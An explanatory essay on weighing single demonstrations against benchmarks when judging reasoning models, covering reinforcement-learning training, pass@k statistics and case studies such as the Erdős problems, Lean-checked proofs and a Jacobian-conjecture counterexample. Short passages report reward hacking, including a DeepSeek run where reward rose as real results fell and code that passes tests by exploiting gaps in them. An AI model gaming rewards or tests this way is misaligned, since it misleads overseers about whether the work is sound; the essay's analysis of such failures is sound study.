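# Weighing Single Demonstrations against Benchmarks in Judging AI Reasoning

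## Reasoning models, benchmarks and anecdotes

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. OpenAI introduced the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and people have argued ever since about what such models can do. They rely on two kinds of evidence, benchmarks and single demonstrations, which often support different conclusions.

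An anecdote is a report of one or a few results that somebody singled out after seeing them. Suppose a mathematician spends an evening with a model, gets a correct proof of a lemma that had held up a paper for a month, and posts it online. The post is the anecdote, and the model proving the lemma is the demonstration. A screenshot of the same model miscounting the letters in a word is also an anecdote. Nobody decided beforehand which tasks would count in either case, so a reader can't tell what else the person tried.

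A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, on which every result counts. A standard example is the AIME, a fifteen-question American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, in which every answer is a whole number. A developer runs the model on every question, compares its answers with the key and publishes the percentage correct.

How far either kind of evidence should move a belief depends partly on how these models are made.

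### From next-word prediction to human preferences

Training starts with a very large amount of text. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. In symbols, it minimises −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over all the tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its first reasoning models from DeepSeek-V3, which it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

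This stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly and is designed to do little else. Given a mathematics problem, it may continue with a solution or with another problem, since textbooks contain both. It has still learned from a great deal of worked reasoning. DeepSeek's preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) mentions that the training text for V3 included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written.

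To turn a base model into an assistant, developers first show it example requests with good responses. Then they usually train it on preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they would prefer, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards responses with a high predicted score. A language model can also replace the human judges, as when DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to judge 66,000 comparisons for R1.

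A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained hard enough on its scores will drift towards responses that score well without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking. DeepSeek saw it in one run, where the reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, got worse. The company therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning.

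### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the result, so nobody has to guess whether a person would approve. A training signal based on such a check is called a verifiable reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where it works: mathematics, code that has to pass tests, formal logic, factual questions with answers in a database, and games that end in a win or a loss.

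The procedure is simple to describe. Take a question with a known answer and have the model answer it several times. Check each answer automatically. Then adjust the parameters so that the answers that did better than the group become more likely and the others less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known version, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, each answer gets an "advantage":

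$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a model gives eight answers to one question, two of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared distances from the mean average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433 (dividing by eight; some software divides by seven, which changes the numbers a little). Each correct answer gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The training step raises the probability of the two correct answers strongly and lowers the probability of the six wrong ones more gently.

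Under this formula, if only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so training reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. This kind of training therefore depends on problems that the model already solves some of the time. Because each answer is judged only against the others in its group, developers tend to sample many answers per question, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. DeepSeekMath, for example, used 64 answers per question.

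In the basic version, every token of an answer also gets the same advantage. If an answer contains two mistakes but still reaches the right number, the mistaken steps get as much credit as the steps of a correct derivation. This is one reason to ask whether the written reasoning can be trusted, though that is a separate question. The full method adds a cap on how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability and a penalty for moving far from a reference copy of the model.

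*The Hitchhiker's Guide* says the key advantage of verifiable rewards is that there is no flawed reward model to exploit. It makes one exception, for solutions that pass the check without being correct, such as code that exploits gaps in the tests. That exception is rather large for programming, because checking a whole number against an answer key is close to foolproof, while a test suite can miss errors in any case its writers left out.

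### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It described the model's training only in outline, saying that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to make productive use of its chain of thought, the intermediate text that a reasoning model produces before its final answer. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, the body of the announcement gives 12%, while the appendix gives 9.3% for a single answer and 13.4% for a majority vote among 64. The gap between the two models is so wide that the choice of figure hardly matters, but it would matter if their scores were closer. OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary instead.

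DeepSeek published its recipe in January 2025, and outsiders could finally see how a reasoning model is trained. The simplest example is an experimental model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with its V3 base model and skipped the usual training on example responses. It rewarded only correct final answers and the required layout, with the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers for each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

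Over that run, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote. Guo, Yang and colleagues report these figures in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the work that *Nature* published in September 2025. As training went on, the answers grew longer and included more checking and backtracking, although nobody had asked for longer answers.

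The paper contains an anecdote of its own, a passage in which a half-trained R1-Zero stops partway through an equation, writes "Wait, wait", refers to an "aha moment" and starts again. Taken alone, the passage shows only that this happened once, in a transcript that the researchers chose. But they also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", which became five to seven times as frequent over the course of training. "Wait" itself was nearly absent early on, occasional between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and common after step 8,000. People remember the passage, but the count is much better evidence of a change in behaviour.

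R1-Zero's output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added several thousand example conversations, more rounds of fine-tuning and the preference training described above. R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam, so the additions mostly made the model easier to use and better at following instructions.

R1-Zero supports the conclusion that rewarding correct answers is enough to produce long, self-correcting solutions in a large base model. Size seems to have mattered, since DeepSeek's early attempts with two much smaller models made no progress on the AIME. Researchers still disagree about whether the training creates new abilities or makes existing ones reliable, and progress on that question requires statistics on repeated attempts.

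### Training recipes in 2026

Reinforcement learning against rules or automatic checkers is now the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning, according to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). It has also become practical for small projects. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model that learned to control a simulated robot by writing code. In each round, the model attempted 16 tasks eight times each, and GRPO compared each attempt with the other seven at the same task, as in the worked example. Training used no demonstrations of the tasks.

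Large models go through more stages. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the fullest recent account. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists for mathematics, coding, agent work (tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps) and other domains, training each on example responses and then with GRPO. It then merges more than ten specialists into a single model, which writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the specialists assign to them.

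For tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek has stopped using the old kind of reward model. The language model now grades the attempts itself against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it as a grader at the same time. DeepSeek had warned earlier, in the R1 preprint, that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. It now reports "highly robust scoring", which may well be right, but DeepSeek is assessing its own grader.

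DeepSeek's training recipe is one example of current practice, and perhaps not a typical one. The developers of the strongest closed models publish much less about their training.

### Computation at answering time

A conventional language model uses roughly the same small amount of computation for each token and usually writes a short answer. A reasoning model can use far more on a hard question than on an easy one by writing more before it answers. DeepSeek measured this on problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 on the simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7%, with an average of 711 tokens.

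Developers can also raise accuracy by running the model many times and either taking the most common answer or having a second program score the answers and keep the best. On the AIME, OpenAI raised o1's score from 74% to 83% by voting among 64 answers, and to 93% by ranking 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function. Voting helps a weak model much less. GPT-4o still got only 13.4% with 64 votes, because its attempts are independent and the most common answer can still be wrong. In a long chain of thought, by contrast, a model can build on and correct its earlier steps.

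The time models spend reasoning has grown quickly. In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, OpenAI researcher Brown (2026) says that o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Today's systems, with software around the model that keeps it going, work for days or weeks. Brown argues that scores should always be plotted as a curve against computation or time. The argument is fairly strong for anyone worried about misuse, since by Brown's account safety tests typically cost less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million.

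Developers now let users set the reasoning budget. DeepSeek-V4 has three modes, the lowest of which skips the reasoning, and DeepSeek trained each with its own length penalty and context limit. With a larger budget, the smaller of the two V4 models comes close to the larger one on reasoning tasks. Readers therefore need to know the mode as well as the model's name to tell exactly what somebody tested.

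### What this means for evidence

A reasoning model may give different answers to the same question because the software running it picks each token at random, according to probabilities the model produces. Always picking the most likely token would remove the randomness, but DeepSeek found that this made R1 repeat itself and made results erratic from one training checkpoint to the next. DeepSeek therefore sampled 64 answers to each AIME question and reported the average accuracy. This average is pass@1, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. R1's pass@1 was 79.8% and its pass@64 was 90.0%.

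Those two figures measure different things. Capability is what a model can do under favourable conditions, with enough attempts, time and help with incidental obstacles. If a model finds a valid proof of a theorem in three attempts out of 64, proving it is within the model's capability, provided that someone can pick out the valid attempts. Reliability is how often a model succeeds on a typical attempt at a given kind of task. If the model does about as well on similar theorems, its reliability on them is about 5%, and a user who asks once will almost certainly not get a valid proof. An anecdote about a success is mostly evidence of capability, but people tend to take it as evidence of reliability.

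Results also depend on how many attempts a model is allowed, sometimes more than on anything else. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the contestants' rules of ten hours and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. A report that leaves out the number of submissions could accurately describe the model as either an average contestant or a gold medallist.

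Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory, repeated attempts and checks. With DeepSeek-V4, even a trivial detail of the harness can matter. When the model uses tools in the way its developers intended, it keeps all its earlier reasoning. In ordinary conversation, it discards that reasoning whenever the user sends a new message. Some agent frameworks pass tool output to the model as though a user had typed it, and DeepSeek warns that the model may then lose the benefit of the stored reasoning. A tester using such a framework could blame the model for losing track of the problem. The wording of the prompt can also hurt performance. R1 did consistently worse when the prompt included a few solved examples, a standard way of helping older models.

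Finally, a reasoning model's gains on one kind of task may not carry over to others, because training on verifiable rewards favours tasks that a program can check quickly. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 were trained from the same base model. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME against V3's 39.2%, but on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, it scored 49.2% against 42.0%. DeepSeek attributes the smaller gain to having done little reinforcement learning on software tasks, which take a long time to evaluate. In OpenAI's tests, human judges preferred o1-preview (the early release of o1) to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics and coding, but not on some natural-language tasks.

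Later developers have put much of the missing effort into software and agent work. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) notes that by mid-2026 they were judging their flagship models mainly on long tasks of that kind. Grading by models, as in DeepSeek-V4, may narrow the gap for tasks that no program can check. Still, a striking proof is much stronger evidence of a model's ability at proofs and similar tasks than of its ability to, say, draft contracts. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a program can score, because automatic scoring makes them convenient for testing as well as training.

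## How a single result is reported and what the model itself did

An anecdote is someone's description of an event, and most readers see it only after several other people have retold it. The details most easily lost in retelling are what the model was given, how much people helped it, and how they knew the output was right. Without those details, a reader can't tell what the model itself did.

### Ten months of code in an hour

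In September 2024, the month OpenAI announced o1, the astrophysicist Kyle Kabasares reported that the model had reproduced in about an hour code that had taken some ten months of his doctoral work. According to a short second-hand account in Russian published by Astana Hub, a Kazakh technology park, he used six prompts, and the program ran on synthetic data that o1 had generated at his request. He said this was why the work went so quickly. His real research used telescope observations. The new program would need more input data and processing in other software to work properly, and Kabasares concluded that it could serve only as a starting point.

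His published research shows roughly what such code has to do. In *Black Hole Mass Measurements of Early-Type Galaxies NGC 1380 and NGC 6861* (2022), Kabasares and colleagues weighed the black holes at the centres of two galaxies by measuring how fast gas moves around them. The gas orbits in a thin disk, and its speed at distance r from the centre is roughly v = √(GM/r), where M is the total mass of the black hole, stars and gas inside the orbit. The program starts with trial values for at least nine unknown quantities, including the black hole's mass and the tilt of the disk. It calculates how fast the gas should be moving towards or away from Earth at each point, blurs the result as the telescope would, and compares it with the observations. It then adjusts the trial values until the match is as close as possible.

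Much of the difficulty lies outside that program. In NGC 1380, dust hides part of the starlight, so the astronomers had to estimate the mass of the stars from an image they knew to be incomplete. A correction based on colour did not fully remove the effect of the dust. They then built four models of the galaxy's starlight, each assuming a different amount of dust, and got a range of masses for the black hole.

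Synthetic data leaves all of this out, and it is also a weak test of the part that remains. Suppose the program mistakenly used v² = 2GM/r instead of v² = GM/r. (Nobody has reported such an error in o1's code.) If o1 made the synthetic data with the same wrong formula, the program would return 100 million solar masses for a simulated black hole of that mass, and the test would miss the error. With a real galaxy, the program would give about half the true mass. A better check would be to run the new program on the original observations and compare the answer with the published one. Astana Hub mentions no such comparison.

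AI/ML API's *GPT o1*, a marketing article from a company that sells access to AI models, appears to tell the same story more favorably. Kabasares is called "Alex" and is still a doctoral student struggling with the code, and the ten months are described as a "year-long" challenge. The article presents the synthetic data as an advantage and reduces the limitations to a remark about "additional fine-tuning". It does report, as Astana Hub does not, that Alex gave o1 the methods section of a research paper and no example code. It also quotes Alex's reaction, which begins "Oh my God—it ran!", though the hour established little more than that the code ran.

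If Kabasares gave o1 the methods section of his paper, then his ten months and o1's one hour were not spent on the same task. A researcher writes a methods section after discarding the approaches that failed, so o1 would have started from a description of the one that worked. Kabasares also built on earlier work. The 2022 paper describes its method as a Python adaptation of a framework that other astronomers had written in an older language.

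Contamination may also affect the result, meaning that the task's answer, or something close to it, was in the model's training data or search results. If the 2022 paper describes the code in question, which is a reasonable guess, the method had been public for two years when o1 came out. Neither account makes clear whether the code was also public. A model that had seen the code might only need to recall it, and it would be much more impressive for a model that had seen only the equations to turn them into a working program.

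On this evidence, o1, a model from 2024, could turn a written description of a specialised method into a program that ran, with six prompts from someone who knew the subject well. That is useful to know, but it is much less than doing ten months of doctoral research in an hour.

### "Found solutions"

In Kabasares's case, the person closest to the event described it carefully, but others retold it carelessly. A year later, people inside OpenAI left out the important detail themselves.

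Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that the English mathematician Thomas Bloom started collecting them on a website in 2023, mainly for his own use, and marked each as open or solved. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* traces the trouble to an evening in October 2025, when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site and thought problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. In the past he would have searched Google for a reference, but this time he asked ChatGPT, which supplied one. He then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and they used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

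eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) follows the story from post to post. Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote first, about problem 339 alone, and began: "GPT-5-pro is superhuman at literature search." He put the word "solved" in quotation marks and explained that the model had realised somebody had solved the problem 20 years earlier. Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Finally Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and added that all of them had been open for decades.

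A problem "listed as open" on a website may already have been solved, so calling it "previously unsolved" is a stronger claim. This change of wording made GPT-5's good literature search sound like ten new theorems. The verb "found" made the mistake easy, because it can mean either locating an existing solution or working out a new one. The Decoder points out that Bubeck also used the phrase "found solutions", although he knew what the model had contributed. About 100,000 people saw his post, according to Marcus in *Erdosgate*.

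Bloom replied that Weil's claim was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom hadn't known about, and "open" on the site meant only that he had not seen a solution. The Decoder reported that he complained of a "misinterpretation", which shifts the fault from the writer to the readers. Weil and Bubeck both deleted their posts. Bubeck later wrote that he had been excited about how such tools help researchers navigate existing knowledge, not about new discoveries. Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, did not believe Bubeck's first explanation. Bubeck's earlier post about problem 339 was accurate and fairly careful, but the later one was not.

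Despite the embarrassment, finding the papers was a real result. Bloom had spent more than two years on these problems and did not know of the papers. They are hard to find because a proof may use different terminology and never mention Erdős. Google's Gemini, for example, found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that settles problem 1089, although whoever wrote it did not realise this. A keyword search would probably miss such a remark, because recognising that it answers a question posed in different terms takes some grasp of the mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that calling the models "just a search engine" was a mistake, since one had pointed him to a result that let him finish a proof.

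In the 20 months before September 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's list changed from open to solved. From October to early February, AI tools helped change the status of about 100, mostly by finding old papers. That is more than four times the earlier monthly rate. Some of the increase is probably due to people, since Bloom had added a comments section in August and the site became much busier. Even so, the October episode was strong evidence that GPT-5 could search the mathematical literature, but almost no evidence that it could prove new theorems.

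### Whether somebody had already solved it

After Bloom's correction, people who followed the Erdős problems knew to look for earlier solutions, but two months later two enthusiasts missed one. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price had been giving batches of the problems to GPT-5.2. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a language model had fully autonomously resolved an Erdős problem that humans had not. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time he had made it, and asked others to search the literature more thoroughly.

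By 4 January 2026, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to produce a proof of problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. This time nobody could find an earlier solution.

The 1977 paper refutes the claim that GPT-5.2 was the first to solve problem 333, but its bearing on the claim about the model's ability is less clear. In October, GPT-5 supplied references, so readers could check where the answers came from. In December, GPT-5.2 produced a proof, and readers can't tell from a proof alone whether the model recalled the argument or worked it out. A close match with the 1977 paper would suggest recall, while an unfamiliar approach would suggest new work. Without that comparison, problem 333 is poor evidence that GPT-5.2 could settle open questions.

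Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that problem 397, one of the supposedly open problems for which GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof in January, had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Competition problems and their solutions are widely available online, so a model may well have trained on this one.

In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported results that give a rough idea of how often this happens. The team had worked systematically through 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open, solving four and finding forgotten published solutions to nine more. A reader in early 2026 should therefore have given odds of about two to one that an obscure problem from that list already had an answer, until somebody had searched properly. Those odds should fall as people remove the already solved problems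 from the list, and they would be much lower for a famous conjecture, because hundreds of specialists would know about a solution.

Nobody can prove that a problem has no earlier solution, because a search can miss one, even when experts are looking for their own work. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians challenged AI systems with ten problems from their unpublished research, in a test called First Proof. They had first tried the problems on language models to check that no answers were in circulation. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who set one of the problems, had overlooked a partial proof of it that turned up soon after the challenge in an archived copy of his personal website.

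In August 2026, OpenAI released results on ten open problems, all with computer-checked proofs. Liu notes that researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. The researchers do not dispute that the theorems are true, but if they are right about the source of the ideas, the model deserves less credit for finding the proofs.

A new result need not be difficult. Liu describes problem 728 as open but minor, and says it was solved with known methods. Many strong mathematicians tried and failed to solve some of Erdős's problems, while others stayed open because hardly anybody tried them. Both kinds can be described as "unsolved for decades," so a reader judging a problem's difficulty needs to know who had worked on it and for how long.

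### How much people steered

Barreto and Price noticed early on that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to write prompts that made the problem seem easier than it was. Barreto called this "gaslighting" the model. Price also developed a routine of asking a chatbot for a solution, giving the solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeating this until something looked workable. Companies automate the same kind of loop in a harness.

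That is a lot of human effort, but very little of it is mathematics. Price says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the proofs he gets, so he is unlikely to have supplied their ideas. The routine is elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and budget that people use to bring out what a model can do. The resulting proof is good evidence of what GPT-5.2 Pro could do when someone managed it well.

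The mathematician Terence Tao had a different experience with o1 in September 2024. Willison (2024) quotes him as writing that o1 could reach a correct and well-written solution if given "a lot of hints and prodding", but did not come up with the key ideas itself. Tao compared the experience to advising a mediocre graduate student. The headline "AI proves theorem" could describe both cases, even though Tao's hints contained mathematics that the model lacked.

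If the person prompting the model could not have supplied the missing idea, the model must have found or remembered it. If the person could have supplied it, the transcript matters a great deal, because experts can give away more than they intend. "Are you sure about the fourth step?" looks like a neutral question, but an expert tends to ask it when the fourth step is wrong. Kabasares's six prompts could have been anything from pasted error messages to corrections of the physics, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

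Some reports disclose how a person steered the model. Anthropic's *Vibe physics* is a physicist's account of guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in theoretical physics. The work took two weeks instead of the usual year, and required more than 110 drafts, 36 million tokens and over 40 hours of computing on the physicist's own machine. The physicist found Claude "sloppy enough" that only someone with expertise in the field could judge whether its work was accurate. If the account were shortened to "a year of physics in two weeks", it would sound much like the story about o1 and the doctoral code. The full account is about how much faster an expert can work with a model, and it supports no conclusion about what the model would have produced for a beginner. Anthropic has an interest in publishing such a story, but the attention given to Claude's sloppiness suggests that it is more than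 an advertisement.

How much people steered the model on one problem is separate from how many other problems they tried without success. Barreto and Price worked through batches of problems, so their success with problem 728 has to be judged alongside their failures, however little help the model had on it.

### Who verified it

The fluency of a proof is almost no evidence that it is correct. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped run First Proof, said that a model would produce a solution 90% of the time and sound confident about it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto looked through many of the circulating attempts and found most of them bogus, though a few seemed like they might be right. Models have improved a great deal since February 2026, but Bloom now receives papers of 100 or 200 pages that no human has read, in which an AI system wrote the proof, checked it and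 drafted the text.

A second model is a better check than none, but it can still miss a lot. Liu describes a number theory paper that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, reviewed over twelve rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, a checking agent that Liu presents as partly his own group's work, then found one. It also found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that the company's internal model had passed. Liu has a stake in OSVerify, and these are selected cases. But specific errors are easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out, so the cases are still good reason not to treat a check by another AI as conclusive.

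For problem 728, Barreto used Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, to produce a formal proof, which is written so that a program such as Lean can check every step. In an ordinary paper, an author may write "it follows easily that", and the reader has to judge whether it does. Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps, and a small, well-tested core of the program does the checking. The check is the same whether the author is a professor, an undergraduate or a language model, so others had good reason to accept Barreto and Price's claim at once, even though the two had little standing in mathematics.

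The method now works on a very large scale. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as a Lean formalisation of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. Readers can accept the theorem without reading the whole formalisation, which no one is going to do.

People need to read the formal statement, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the theorem as typed, which may not be the intended one. Suppose a problem asks whether any number n satisfies a certain equation, and the formal version doesn't exclude n = 0, which satisfies it trivially. Lean would then accept a one-line proof. Erdős's problems are prone to this kind of error because he sometimes stated them ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

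The same issue arises with bigger results. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Critics questioned whether the formal statement matched the informal one, and Liu stresses that the version with a force is expected to be much easier than the famous problem, which has none. A reader who saw only "Navier–Stokes" and "verified in Lean" could easily have believed that OpenAI had solved the famous problem. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof for the version without a force in November.

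A formal proof also doesn't show whether a result is new or how much a person steered the model. If Barreto had formalised the proof for problem 333, its correctness would have been beyond doubt, but the problem had already been solved 48 years earlier.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is a useful case because the result is easy to check. A polynomial map takes a point (x, y, z) to another point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant, calculated from the map's derivatives, measures roughly how much the map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. A map with such a determinant refutes the conjecture if it sends two different points to the same point, because no map can send that point back to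 both.

In July 2026, Alpöge posted one on X that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Aragon, in *One Tiny Map*, writes it out in full. With u as shorthand for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the point (a, b, c), where

$$\begin{aligned} a &= u^3 z + u(3u+1)\,y^2 \\ b &= y + 3x\left[u^2 z + (3u+1)\,y^2\right] \\ c &= x\,(2 - 3xy - x^2 z) \end{aligned}$$

At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy = −3/2, so u and 3u + 1 are both −1/2. The first coordinate of the result is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. At (0, 0, −1/4), nearly every term vanishes, and the result is again (−1/4, 0, 0). The determinant takes more algebra, but it is −2 everywhere. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* provides short Mathematica code for readers who would rather use a computer.

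Mathematicians therefore did not have to take Anthropic's word for the result. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that others had verified it by the time Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London woke up the next morning. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated 20 July, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it independently in Isabelle, a proof checker comparable to Lean. Their code, *Theory Jacobian_Counterexample*, encodes the map as a symbolic expression and proves the determinant's value as a theorem, so the check does not rely on trying sample points. A mismatch between the formal and informal statements is much less of a worry than with Navier–Stokes, because the conjecture is short and its terms are standard.

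An earlier solution is also unlikely, because the conjecture was so well known that a published counterexample would almost certainly have been noticed. The result is narrower than "the Jacobian conjecture is false" may suggest to a specialist, since it covers only three dimensions and above. Experts mostly care about two dimensions, where the question remains open.

Outsiders have a much harder time establishing how Alpöge and Claude produced the map. The announcement was a casual social media post, which Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* quotes in its title. According to Ramos and colleagues, the post credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Journalists divided the credit in different ways. Roytburg writes that an AI model resolved the problem. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves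 a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* credits AI in the headline, but its text describes Alpöge using the model to approach the conjecture. Monash Lens credits Alpöge with finding the counterexample using Fable.

Claude might have found the map after a single request to look for a counterexample. Alpöge might have suggested a promising family of maps and left Claude to solve for the coefficients. Or Claude might have written a search program and run it on thousands of candidates, while an expert decided which results to pursue. All of these possibilities fit the announcement and end with the same three polynomials, but they suggest quite different things about the model.

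Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 87 years without finding such a map, and one turned up soon after a strong model joined the search, so the model probably made a real difference. The evidence is weaker because many of those mathematicians believed the conjecture and presumably spent their time trying to prove it instead of looking for a counterexample. Mathew's part may therefore matter, since deciding to look for a counterexample could itself have been an important step. Outsiders would need the prompts and logs, or the word of the people involved, to find out how much was left for Claude to do. One of those people, Alpöge, works for the company that makes the model.

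## What one success says about how often a model succeeds

Suppose a demonstration passes all of those checks: the output is correct, no earlier solution exists, and nobody supplied the key idea. Suppose also that the testers chose the task in advance, gave the model one attempt, and would have reported a failure just as readily. Few real reports meet these conditions, but assuming them reduces the problem to a simple question of probability.

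Let p be the probability that the model succeeds on one attempt at this task. One success proves that p is not zero, so it refutes the claim that the model can never do the task, but it doesn't strictly rule out any other value of p. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when the underlying probability is low, a one-off success may show that something is feasible but gives little information about a typical attempt.

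### One attempt, worked through

Imagine only two possibilities. Either success is common for this model and task (p = 0.5) or it is rare (p = 0.02). Before the attempt, a sceptical reader gives "common" a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule says to multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the success is under one hypothesis than under the other:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.5}{0.02} = \frac{1}{9} \times 25 = \frac{25}{9}$$

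Odds of 25 to 9 are a probability of 25/34, or about 74%. A single success has therefore led a sceptic to think that success is probably common. A second success on a second attempt would raise the probability to almost 99%.

That is a big change, but the reader should still expect the next attempt to fail. The chance that it succeeds is 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 0.02, or about 37%, up from about 7% before the first attempt.

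The result also depends on which success rates are being compared. If "rare" means p = 0.2 instead of 0.02, the likelihood ratio is only 2.5, and the same success raises the probability of "common" from 10% to about 22%. One success is therefore much better evidence that a model succeeds about half the time rather than almost never than that it succeeds about half the time rather than one time in five.

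A reader with no idea of the model's success rate, p, might start with a uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After one success, the probability that p is below x is x². Setting x² = 0.05 gives x ≈ 0.22, so the reader can be 95% sure that the model succeeds at least 22% of the time.

Much of that conclusion comes from the prior rather than the single attempt. A uniform prior gives the model an even chance before it has tried, which is generous for a hard task. With a prior that favours low values and averages 10% (a density of 9(1 − p)⁸), one success gives a 95% lower bound of about 4% and a best estimate for p of 18%. Classical statistics, which uses no prior, puts the bound at 5%, because a model with p = 0.05 would succeed one time in 20. For a task that looked very hard beforehand, one success therefore leaves p = 0.05 well within the plausible range.

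### From one task to similar tasks

So far p has described one particular task, but readers usually want to know about tasks of that kind. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example in which a model succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of a large collection of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%.

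If the model solves a task drawn at random, that task is probably one of the easier ones (the chance is 0.2/0.35, or 57%), so a second attempt at it would succeed about 54% of the time. The chance of success on another task drawn at random from the collection is still 35%. For a reader who already knows how the model does on the collection, the success is evidence only about that task. Otherwise, it is also evidence about the other tasks, though weaker.

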